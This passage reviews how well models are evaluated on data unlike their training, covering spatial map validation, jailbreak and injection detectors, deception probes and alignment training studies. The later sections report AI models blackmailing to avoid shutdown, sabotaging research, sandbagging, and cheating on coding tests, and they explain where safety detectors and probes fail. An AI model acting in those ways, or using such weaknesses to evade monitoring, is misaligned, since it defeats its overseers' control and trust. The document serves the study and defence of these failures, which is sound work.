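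A plot of error against distance from the nearest training case is useful for any data with a sensible measure of distance, such as days between records or the share of letters that differ between two protein sequences. The modeller sorts the test cases into bands by distance and plots the average error in each band beside the baseline's error. The model does no better than the baseline beyond the distance where the two curves meet. Roberts and colleagues use the term "forecast horizon" for the point at which predictions become too poor to be useful.

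The plot can also be used to correct a test score. Suppose a detector is wrong on 10% of cases close to the training data, 20% at middling distances and 40% far away. If the test set contains these cases in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%, the measured error rate is 13%. If the proportions in use are 20%, 30% and 50%, the expected error rate is 28%. The correction assumes that cases at the same distance are equally hard in the test and in use, and it requires some test cases in every distance band.

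Another way to check whether a split is realistic is to train a classifier to distinguish training cases from deployment cases. The modeller labels the training cases 0 and a sample of deployment cases 1, fits the classifier to part of the combined data and measures its AUC on the rest. This does not require the outcomes of the deployment cases. The nearer the AUC is to 0.5, the less difference the classifier has found between the two sets. The modeller then repeats the process with the test cases in place of the deployment cases. If the split is realistic, the two AUCs should be similar.

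A high AUC does not prove that a model will fail, because the classifier may be using a harmless difference between the datasets, such as file format. A model can also fail when the AUC is low, because comparing inputs alone can't reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The classifier also doesn't detect copied cases or shared patients. After a random split, the training and test sets have the same distribution, so the AUC is about 0.5 however many near-duplicates they share. The plot of distances would show those near-duplicates as many test cases at a distance close to zero.

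### The dispute over maps

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) objected to the kind of test Ploton and colleagues used. A map's accuracy is its average error over all the places on it, including those close to training points. A test that excludes those places measures the error only in the harder parts of the map.

Wadoux and colleagues prefer to collect a new probability sample, in which every location has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The average error on this sample (weighted if the chances differ) is an unbiased estimate of the average error on the map, even if neighbouring places are alike and some test points are beside training points. The estimate relies on selecting the test locations independently, not on the measured values being independent.

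To test their argument, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon, 928 by 1,642 km, as the truth, so they could compute a model's real error at every point. They drew 500 training samples of 500 squares each for three sampling patterns: evenly spaced, random and clustered. Ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the first two but too optimistic for the clustered samples. Both spatial designs were too pessimistic, and the buffered one, with a radius of 350 km, severely overestimated the error for all three patterns.

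These results conflict with those of Roberts and colleagues less than the title implies, because the two groups defined true error differently. Roberts and colleagues measured it on new landscapes, which is the error a modeller needs to know when predicting biomass in another region. Wadoux and colleagues measured it on the map that had supplied the training points, so their definition suits a modeller who wants to fill in an existing map.

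The African inventories were strongly clustered, with large unsampled areas between them. Wadoux and colleagues also found ordinary cross-validation too optimistic when samples were clustered in this way. The accuracy of a map of the whole region could well lie between Ploton's two figures.

Wadoux and colleagues saw no proper solution to the conflict between keeping test points independent and avoiding needless extrapolation. Mila, Mateu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, replied by giving up independence as the goal. They chose which training points to leave out so that the distances between test and training points matched the distances that the model would face when filling in the map. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted the idea to large datasets, with the following steps:

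1. For every location on the map, find the distance to the nearest training point.
2. For every training point, find the distance to the nearest other training point. If these distances are not significantly shorter than those in step 1, the sample isn't clustered, and a random split is good enough.
3. Otherwise, group the training points into clusters, trying many different numbers of clusters. For each number, merge the clusters into k parts for cross-validation.
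4. For each resulting split, find the distance from every held-out point to the nearest point in the other parts. Choose the split whose distances are most like those in step 1.

The last step compares two curves. Let G_use(r) be the share of map locations with a training point within distance r, and G_cv(r) the same share for held-out points. The mismatch is the area between the curves:

$$W=\int \left|G_{cv}(r)-G_{use}(r)\right|\,dr$$

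If every held-out point were 10 km from its nearest training point and every map location were 30 km from its nearest training point, W would be 20 km. In simulations on a map of the Iberian Peninsula, with 100 training points arranged in five different patterns, the method gave reasonably reliable estimates for all five. Ordinary cross-validation failed on clustered samples, and splitting by spatial clusters mostly overestimated the error. Splits with a smaller W gave more accurate estimates, and a linear fit on W explained between 60% and 73% of the variation in how far the estimates were off.

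Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, later repeated Wadoux's Amazon simulation and added two sampling patterns. In one, parts of the map had no training points, and in the other, the model predicted for a separate region. Distance matching was reliable in every pattern except the separate region, where both it and spatial blocks overestimated accuracy. Matching distances cannot help when the new region has conditions absent from the training data. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy only for the model's "area of applicability", meaning places whose predictor values are no further from the training data than those of the held-out cases were. Because a random split holds out cases close to the training data, the high accuracy it gives applies only to a small area.

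A modeller can also keep the split and weight the test errors. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues weighted them by how densely each area had been sampled, but Linnenbrink and colleagues report that the resulting estimates were considerably off for some sampling patterns. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, choose weights so that the test cases match the map in their distances from training points and in environmental conditions. This extends the correction in the detector example above to several variables. In their simulations it removed most of the bias, or at least reduced it substantially, as long as the test cases covered the whole range of conditions on the map. When they applied it to nitrogen dioxide across Germany, ordinary cross-validation seemed to have overestimated the error, because the monitoring stations were not representative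 of the country. An unrepresentative test set can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

All these methods require knowing where the model will be used. A mapmaker has a complete list of locations, but someone building a detector of harmful prompts has at best a sample of recent ones.

### Training for unseen domains

Machine-learning researchers have also tried to make models less sensitive to changes of domain. In domain generalisation, an algorithm receives labelled data from several domains, such as photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object, and must predict in an unseen domain. Many methods add a penalty or an extra step meant to make the model rely on features that are predictive in all the training domains. The simpler alternative, empirical risk minimisation, pools the domains and minimises the average loss.

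By 2020, many domain generalisation methods had been published, but their developers had used different datasets, network designs and ways of choosing settings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test bed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. When they implemented plain training carefully and tuned all the algorithms in the same way, plain training matched the best results of the specialised methods. Some of the progress reported earlier had probably come from better networks or more tuning.

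The results also depended on which data the researchers used to choose settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. DomainBed has three rules for this choice. One uses held-back data from the training domains, another uses a whole held-out training domain, and the third uses data from the test domain. If colour predicts the label in every training domain but not in the test domain, choosing settings with held-back images from the training domains will favour those that make the model rely on colour, whereas using images from the test domain will favour those that make it ignore colour. The third rule is therefore a form of leakage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that researchers disclose when they had used it, and argued that a method with no rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

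The second rule chooses settings without using the test domain, but it requires many more training runs. With 17 domains, each test leaves 16, and each of those is used in turn to choose settings while the model trains on the other 15. Every setting under consideration therefore takes 272 training runs.

Later work found the same problem with the first rule. In the experiments of *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), versions of a model that scored well on held-back data from the training domains often did badly on the test domain. The paper attributes this largely to misleading correlations that the held-back data share with the training data, and it proposes its own selection method.

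## Safety detectors tested on sources they were not trained on

Developers usually train detectors of harmful prompts on a mixture of public datasets and test them on held-back prompts from the same mixture. Fomin's probe did much worse on datasets left entirely out of training than on this kind of test. This may be partly because a probe can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from, and many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts.

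### How a probe can learn a dataset's format

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token in each. Fomin's probe takes the last layer's numbers for the token that ends the user's message, by which point the model has processed the whole message. If h is this list, the probe's output is

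$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training sets the 4,096 weights in w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 for prompts labelled as attacks and close to 0 for the others. The language model doesn't change, so fitting a probe takes little compute. Running the probe also adds little compute if the model has to process the prompt anyway.

Activations also carry information about a prompt's language and layout, and training a probe gives weight to anything that separates the two labels. In Fomin's collection, six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. For example, all 10,000 Enron emails are labelled harmless, so a probe that recognises their format can label them correctly without using any information about harm.

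Suppose that the activations contain just two useful numbers, which are independent and normally distributed. One reflects harm, and its average is a = 2 standard deviations higher for attacks than for harmless prompts in every dataset. The other reflects format. Its average differs by d = 4 standard deviations between attacks and harmless prompts in the training datasets, but not at all within a new dataset. With plenty of training data, the best linear rule weights the two numbers in the ratio a to d, and its AUCs are

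$$\text{familiar datasets: } \Phi\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{a^2+d^2}{2}}\right)=0.999 \qquad \text{new dataset: } \Phi\left(\tfrac{a^2}{\sqrt{2(a^2+d^2)}}\right)=0.74$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rule that ignored format would score Φ(a/√2), or 0.92, on both. A developer who compared the two rules on familiar datasets would therefore choose the one that does worse on new ones.

### Seventeen datasets held out in turn

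The attacks in the collection include jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails, tool outputs or other material that a model processes for a user. Others are plain harmful requests or attempts to extract a secret password. Fomin ran the comparison on four models.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets held out |
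|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probes on the four models have nearly the same cross-validation scores, but those on the two Qwen models lose about twice as much on new datasets as the others. A partial run on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B gave 0.910, no better than the 8B model. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose the layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, so their scores in the right-hand column are probably a little too high.

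The six datasets with an official test portion allow a dataset-by-dataset comparison of accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B. The two columns use different samples of each dataset.

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
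| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The losses range from 1 to 25 points, and the largest is on jayavibhav. Half of that dataset is harmless, so recognising that a prompt comes from it doesn't reveal the prompt's label. Datasets with a single label therefore can't be the whole explanation. The attacks in jayavibhav may still share a style that attacks elsewhere lack.

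The average also doesn't predict how well the probe will do on a particular new dataset. When each dataset was held out of training, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a set of injections placed in tool outputs, the probe caught 99% with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. The pooled AUC also includes several harmless datasets that the probe classifies accurately whether or not it was trained on them, and Fomin notes that these make the overall gap look smaller. Within the six datasets that contain both labels, the AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

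Holding out one dataset can still leave a similar one in the training set. Fomin tested for this by holding out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, because AdvBench and HarmBench produce similar activations and training on either one had improved accuracy on the other. Accuracy on jailbreaks and injections fell by only about a point. A developer who expects a new category of attack should therefore hold out whole categories, for the same reason that ecologists hold out all the data from an individual animal.

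### The search for shortcuts

To see how easily a detector could recognise datasets, Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations, compared with about 6% for guessing. It was right 96.6% of the time using the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all zero for any one prompt. A detector could therefore use the dataset as a shortcut, although it might not do so.

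For evidence on that, Fomin looked at how the detector's weights change when a dataset is missing. Let w_j be the weight on feature j in a detector trained on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is held out. The feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A retention near 0 means the weight depended on a single dataset, and a negative retention means the weight changes sign without that dataset. Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By that definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma-3-27B. The exact count means little, because raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share on Llama from 14% to 56%. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active far more often on attacks than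 on harmless prompts, so anyone who checked only that would have thought they were good signs of an attack.

A low retention doesn't prove that a feature is about format. A feature that detects a real kind of attack will also lose its weight when the only dataset containing that kind is left out. Removing all the suspected shortcuts from the detector lowered its average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

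Another experiment suggests why they are hard to remove. Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset and deleted them before training the detector. Performance on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 on average. The effect varied greatly between datasets. The share of injections the detector caught rose by 21 points in one email dataset and fell by 34 points in InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps identify attacks, though Fomin calls this evidence of overlap, not proof of a causal link.

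Deleting these directions was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried. Training the detector to keep a classifier from identifying a prompt's dataset gained 0.4 points, but the results varied across runs. Three ways of reweighting the prompts, two by the size of their dataset and one by category of attack, lost between 0.5 and 1 point. Balancing attacks against harmless prompts made no real difference. Setting the suspected shortcut features to zero on Gemma gave the largest gain, 0.7 points. Fomin didn't tune the methods exhaustively, but the results resemble those of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that specialised methods did no better on images than careful ordinary training.

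Fomin names the choice of datasets as one limitation. If the datasets' makers used similar methods, holding one out understates how much performance a detector would lose in deployment. If the collection is unlike real traffic, the estimate could be too high or too low. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which customers of closed models don't have.

### Word-based classifiers on unfamiliar sources

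A detector can also work from the text alone. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers light enough to run on ordinary processors with neural networks that need graphics chips. The lighter classifiers count words and short strings of letters, giving more weight to rare ones. The data were 43,523 prompts from nine sources, and just over half of the prompts were malicious. Majhi and colleagues ran one test with the prompts split at random and another in which they trained on four sources and tested on the remaining five.

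They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious prompts that the classifier flags). F1 is hard to interpret on the held-out sources because that test set contains 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 0.985. The last column below gives the approximate number of harmless prompts flagged, calculated from the published precision and recall.

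| Classifier | F1, random split | F1, held-out sources | Malicious prompts caught, held-out sources | Harmless prompts flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 27% | 7 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26% | 3 |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.114 | 6% | 0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 48% | 19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 67% | 21 |
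| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 98% | 41 |

The six detectors score within 1.4 points of one another on the random split, so the classifiers that need little compute appear to do about as well as the rest, but they miss most of the attacks from the held-out sources. Those sources also differ, at least partly, in the kind of attack they contain. Three of the four training sources consist largely of jailbreaks, while the test sources include the plain harmful requests of AdvBench and HarmBench. Fomin's probe also did badly on these requests when it had not been trained on anything like them.

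The lightweight classifiers also made mistakes with high confidence. LightGBM scored 72% of the held-out attacks as so clearly harmless that a system would not send them to a second classifier for checking. Majhi and colleagues had built a system like this, in which a lightweight classifier handles the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to Mamba, a small neural network. On held-out sources it passed on only a fifth of the prompts, and its F1 rose from 0.435 to 0.573. A classifier that relies on the vocabulary of its training sources has little evidence to use when a prompt contains other words, and its confidence score does not reflect this.

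Majhi and colleagues credit Mamba with recognising the intent behind an attack, but its false alarms make this doubtful. Mamba caught nearly every attack but also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts, roughly twice as many as Gemma, so much of its lead could come from flagging more prompts of every kind. Its training also differed, with a first stage on hate speech, toxicity and personal data, followed by about half a million jailbreak and disguised prompts.

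Training on the test sources can greatly improve a detector's score. When Majhi and colleagues trained Gemma on the random split instead, its F1 on the same five sources rose from 0.795 to 0.997. The random split puts 70% of the prompts into training, so the training data presumably included most of the test prompts.

The ranking reversed when Majhi and colleagues disguised the spelling of prompts from the random split, with LightGBM scoring 0.948 and Gemma 0.687. A detector that does better on new sources may therefore fail on altered spelling, and vice versa.

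### False alarms on real traffic

A detector blocks a prompt when the prompt's score exceeds a threshold, and the best threshold also varies between sources. In Fomin's tests, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets. The usual method is to collect harmless prompts and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, say 5%, score above it. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 50 false alarms for each attack.

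*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such thresholds hold on real traffic. It studied four detectors that use a model's internal signals, including a linear probe, on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and twelve families of jailbreak. Each threshold was set to give a 5% false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a dataset of instructions written for training models. The study then measured false alarms on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. The linear probe's results were as follows.

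| Model | Average AUC | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold at 5% | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

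The threshold set on Dolly prompts to give 5% false alarms gave between 12% and 20% on ToxicChat. Setting it on other ToxicChat prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the probe then caught far fewer attacks. Leakage was part of the cause. The probe had been trained on 300 other Dolly prompts, so it gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low. Leakage can't be the only cause, because GradSafe, a detector that was not trained on Dolly prompts, also exceeded 5% false alarms on all four models. A larger calibration set wouldn't have helped, since equally small samples of ToxicChat gave better thresholds.

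The table also shows how little AUC says about performance at low false-alarm rates. Let T(u) be the share of attacks that a detector catches when it flags a share u of harmless prompts. AUC is the average of T over all values of u:

$$\text{AUC}=\int_0^1 T(u)\,du$$

AUC averages a detector's catch rate over all false-alarm rates, most of which no operator would accept. A detector that catches nothing until it flags more than 1% of harmless prompts can still have an AUC of up to 0.99. Tehabsim and colleagues found cases close to this extreme. On Llama-2, a detector called MTK had an AUC of 0.942 on one family of jailbreaks. It caught 11% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because nearly all the attacks scored just below the threshold that gave the lower rate. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 on the same family and caught 0.2% of the attacks.

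Such gaps were common. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, the detector had an AUC of 0.85 or more on at least one sizeable attack family but caught less than 20% of that family at the 5% false-alarm setting. At the 1% setting, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the share of each family caught at a stated false-alarm rate, and measuring that rate on traffic like the detector's own.

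Adding examples of a missed family to a detector can help it catch that family but can also make it worse on others. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples, half of them malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with examples of the family it had missed. On Llama-3, MTK then caught all the test prompts from that family, up from 0.2%, but its average detection rate on the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the detection rate fell from 44% to 32% on the target family, and the average for the others fell from 47% to about 10%. A developer who adds data from a new source therefore needs to retest on all the old sources.

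These attacks were public and made no attempt to evade the detectors. Attackers who adapt would presumably do better.

### Deception probes and shared templates

Researchers fit a deception probe in the same way, but they label each example by whether the model was being honest. They can't easily collect real lies by a language model, so they mostly instruct it to lie and compare the activations with those from honest answers. The instruction is a confound, as a dataset's format was earlier, because it appears in every deceptive example and in no honest one.

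Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained probes on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on lies about one subject perfectly distinguished lies from honest answers about the other two, with an AUC of 1.000 for all six combinations of training and test subject. But every lie came from the same role-play template, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that had only learned to recognise the template would also have scored 1.000. Because the test changed the subject but kept the template, it could not rule out this explanation, as Nyoma acknowledges.

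A further experiment added a second template, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. When Nyoma trained probes on one template and tested them on the other, the average AUC fell to 0.873 within a model family, and it was 0.821 when the test model also came from a different family. Both figures are well above chance, so the probes had learned something that the two templates share. That could be deception or something that any instruction to play a game would produce. The transfer between families was also fragile. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the deceptive ones, the results involving Phi-3, one of the three families, collapsed or reversed, possibly because the padding itself disturbed that model.

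Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, ran larger tests on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. One dataset had the model answer factual questions truthfully or falsely, another used role-play, and a third contained statements that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. Probes nearly always scored above 0.98 on the kind of data they were trained on, but their scores on other kinds were poor and erratic. On the 27B model, a probe trained on factual questions scored 0.147 on contradicted beliefs, meaning it rated the honest statement as more deceptive in 85% of pairs.

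Kumar also told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. This lowered the average AUC of probes trained on plain answers to 0.652 on the 1B model, 0.759 on the 4B, 0.609 on the 12B and 0.485 on the 27B. Kumar argues that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so erase the cues the probes had learned. When Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the AUC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B.

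Kumar concludes from this that the fragility comes from narrow training data. But the varied styles improved the scores less than it appears. In the same experiment, probes trained only on plain answers scored 0.916 and 0.921 on the four unseen styles, so varied training added about 6 points. The 27B model's score of 0.485 came from an earlier experiment at layer 27, while the later one used layer 34. Most of the recovery therefore occurred without training on any new style, and the choice of layer probably accounts for much of it. Someone deploying a probe has to choose the layer without knowing which styles the probe will be used on.

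The unseen styles also kept the original instruction to lie, and there is direct evidence that the probe responds to this instruction. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probe detected these failed lies as well as the successful ones, with an AUC of at least 0.998 for both on the 4B and 27B models. Kumar suggests that such a probe might still be useful for detecting when a model has been instructed to deceive. Kumar's datasets can't show whether the probe would detect a model that deceives without being instructed to.

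### Finding directions that transfer

When a probe fails on a new source, the activations may lack the information it needs, or training may have picked the wrong part of them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to separate these possibilities on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it in three other situations. The AUC was 0.706 when the model reported on its insider trade, 0.874 when it was asked to confirm what it had done, and 0.606 when it sandbagged, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

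Yoo and Skapars then reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which activations in the role-play data varied most. Probes trained on each new situation with only these components scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The components therefore contained the information needed to classify the new situations, but the role-play probe had relied on the wrong directions.

Yoo and Skapars next searched for a better subset of the components. At each step, the search added the component that most improved the AUC on labelled examples of the new situation, while the probe's weights still came from role-play data alone. With 8 to 15 components, the AUC on examples the search had not used rose to 0.929 for the trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. They describe this as an upper bound, because the search needs labels from the new situation, which someone guarding against an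 unknown form of deception would not have. Choosing the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily did no better than using the full activations.

To avoid needing those labels, they had a language model compare the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, describe the contrast, and rate how well it would carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 components that got the highest rating in two separate runs. A probe on these components scored 0.881 on the trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the upper bound. For sandbagging, it closed 25% of the gap. The confirmations were too easy a test to show differences between the methods.

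Keeping the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both of the harder tests, so the judge's descriptions seem to contain information about what will transfer. The evidence comes from one model, one layer and one training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not alter the components inside the model to check that they represent what the judge described. On sandbagging, the probe's AUC was only 0.662, so it ranked about a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

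## Alignment training measured close to and far from its training data

Unlike a detector, alignment training changes the language model itself. Developers judge the result by how often the model misbehaves in test scenarios. If those scenarios resemble the training scenarios, a low rate of misbehavior may mean only that the model has learned how to act in scenarios of that kind.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety when the model was trained on similar scenarios, and Bayes' rule shows how much weaker. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe everywhere or to be unsafe in situations unlike its training, and that a safe model passes the test 95% of the time. If the developer trained on nothing like the test, an unsafe model might pass 30% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. If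 the developer trained on similar scenarios, even without using any of the test questions, an unsafe model might pass 90% of the time, and a pass raises the probability only to 51%.

### Training on scenarios like the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models. They measured it with three "honeypots", scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the table below, finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so they could not have been in its pretraining data.

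| Training data added | Amount of text | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, in which the model also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More honeypots of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

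The fall to only 15% is surprising because each of the roughly 10,000 transcripts showed the model declining a temptation much like those in the test. The researchers reached 3% by generating new responses with extra instructions, such as to act openly and respect established rules, and deleting those instructions before training. The new responses more often explained why the model would not do the harmful thing.

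On the honeypots alone, the larger dataset looks like a cure. But training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment in Anthropic's automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations and which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on synthetic honeypots and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, yet in situations far from those scenarios it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them. (The two models differ in other ways too, so the honeypots may not be the whole reason.)

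The advice data gave the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit, using about 1/28 as much text as the larger honeypot set. In the advice conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model advises against it or suggests something better. The format differs greatly from the test because the dilemma is the user's and the model takes no actions, but the subject is much closer, since both the advice and the honeypots concern whether a good end justifies breaking the rules.

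The gain also depended on Claude rewriting each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training at all, so distance from the test didn't produce the gain by itself. The researchers also compared many versions of their datasets on the honeypots, so the honeypot results influenced their choice of training data, much as some researchers in domain generalisation had used the test domain to choose their settings. This makes the audits better evidence than the 1%.

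### Midtraining on documents about AI

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining on general text and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Developers can use it to train the model on documents about how AI systems behave, hoping it will apply those expectations in situations that later training examples don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail.

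OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports less encouraging results. The experiment used three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One was trained on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose the aligned action, another on 230,000 documents in which they choose the misaligned action, and the third on neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training that might hide the documents' effect.

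The tests most similar to the training data were multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs, including the questions used to generate the training documents. The three copies of the model scored in the expected order on these tests, with smaller differences on questions drawn from a textbook. Seven chat tests were less similar to the training data. On five of them, the copy trained on aligned documents scored about the same as the copy trained on misaligned ones. The least similar tests had the model act as an agent, for example on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The three copies' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly.

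Both midtrained copies scored at least as well on every chat test as the copy that skipped midtraining, and on one test the copy trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents. Without the copy trained on misaligned documents, a reader could have credited the aligned documents with an improvement that misaligned documents also produced. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model.

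The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the aligned documents did have the advantage on one chat test, blackmail. A study that tested only blackmail would have produced a result like Anthropic's. The documents also differed. Many of Anthropic's described Claude's own character, while OpenAI tried only one set of fictional scenarios, in one quantity.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the method outside those companies, on open models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages, and wrote two sets of midtraining documents. One set taught a charter of seven rules, and the other taught the model to maximise profit. The models trained on each set then learned the task from the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximising profit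 always meant choosing the same crew.

When the charter and profit later called for different choices, the version trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version trained on profit chose profit 92% of the time. Midtraining had determined how the model generalized from ambiguous examples. But the effect was fragile. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit cut charter-following from 90% to 13%. In chat, the altered model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an evaluator who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

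Baines and colleagues also measured transfer directly. The later examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, and the other two appeared only in the midtraining documents. All versions fully learned the five. On the other two, charter midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma-3-27B. These gains shrank when they replaced the documents' demonstrations of the two rules with descriptions. They caution that companies' private methods may differ from theirs.

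### Rewarding good conduct in conversation

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, transferred further in an experiment at OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with synthetic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a baseline model on only the usual data, with the same amount of computing. The new model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests built outside OpenAI or separately within it. The improvement was significant on 30 tests, and the new model was significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

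All 53 results compare the same two models. They are good evidence that this model improved in many ways, but they provide little evidence about how much the gain would vary if OpenAI repeated the training.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. On programming tasks with no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In a separate control with the full range of topics, they kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. They found no significant improvement on any of ten tests, so the gains depended on the reward and not only on exposure to the conversations.

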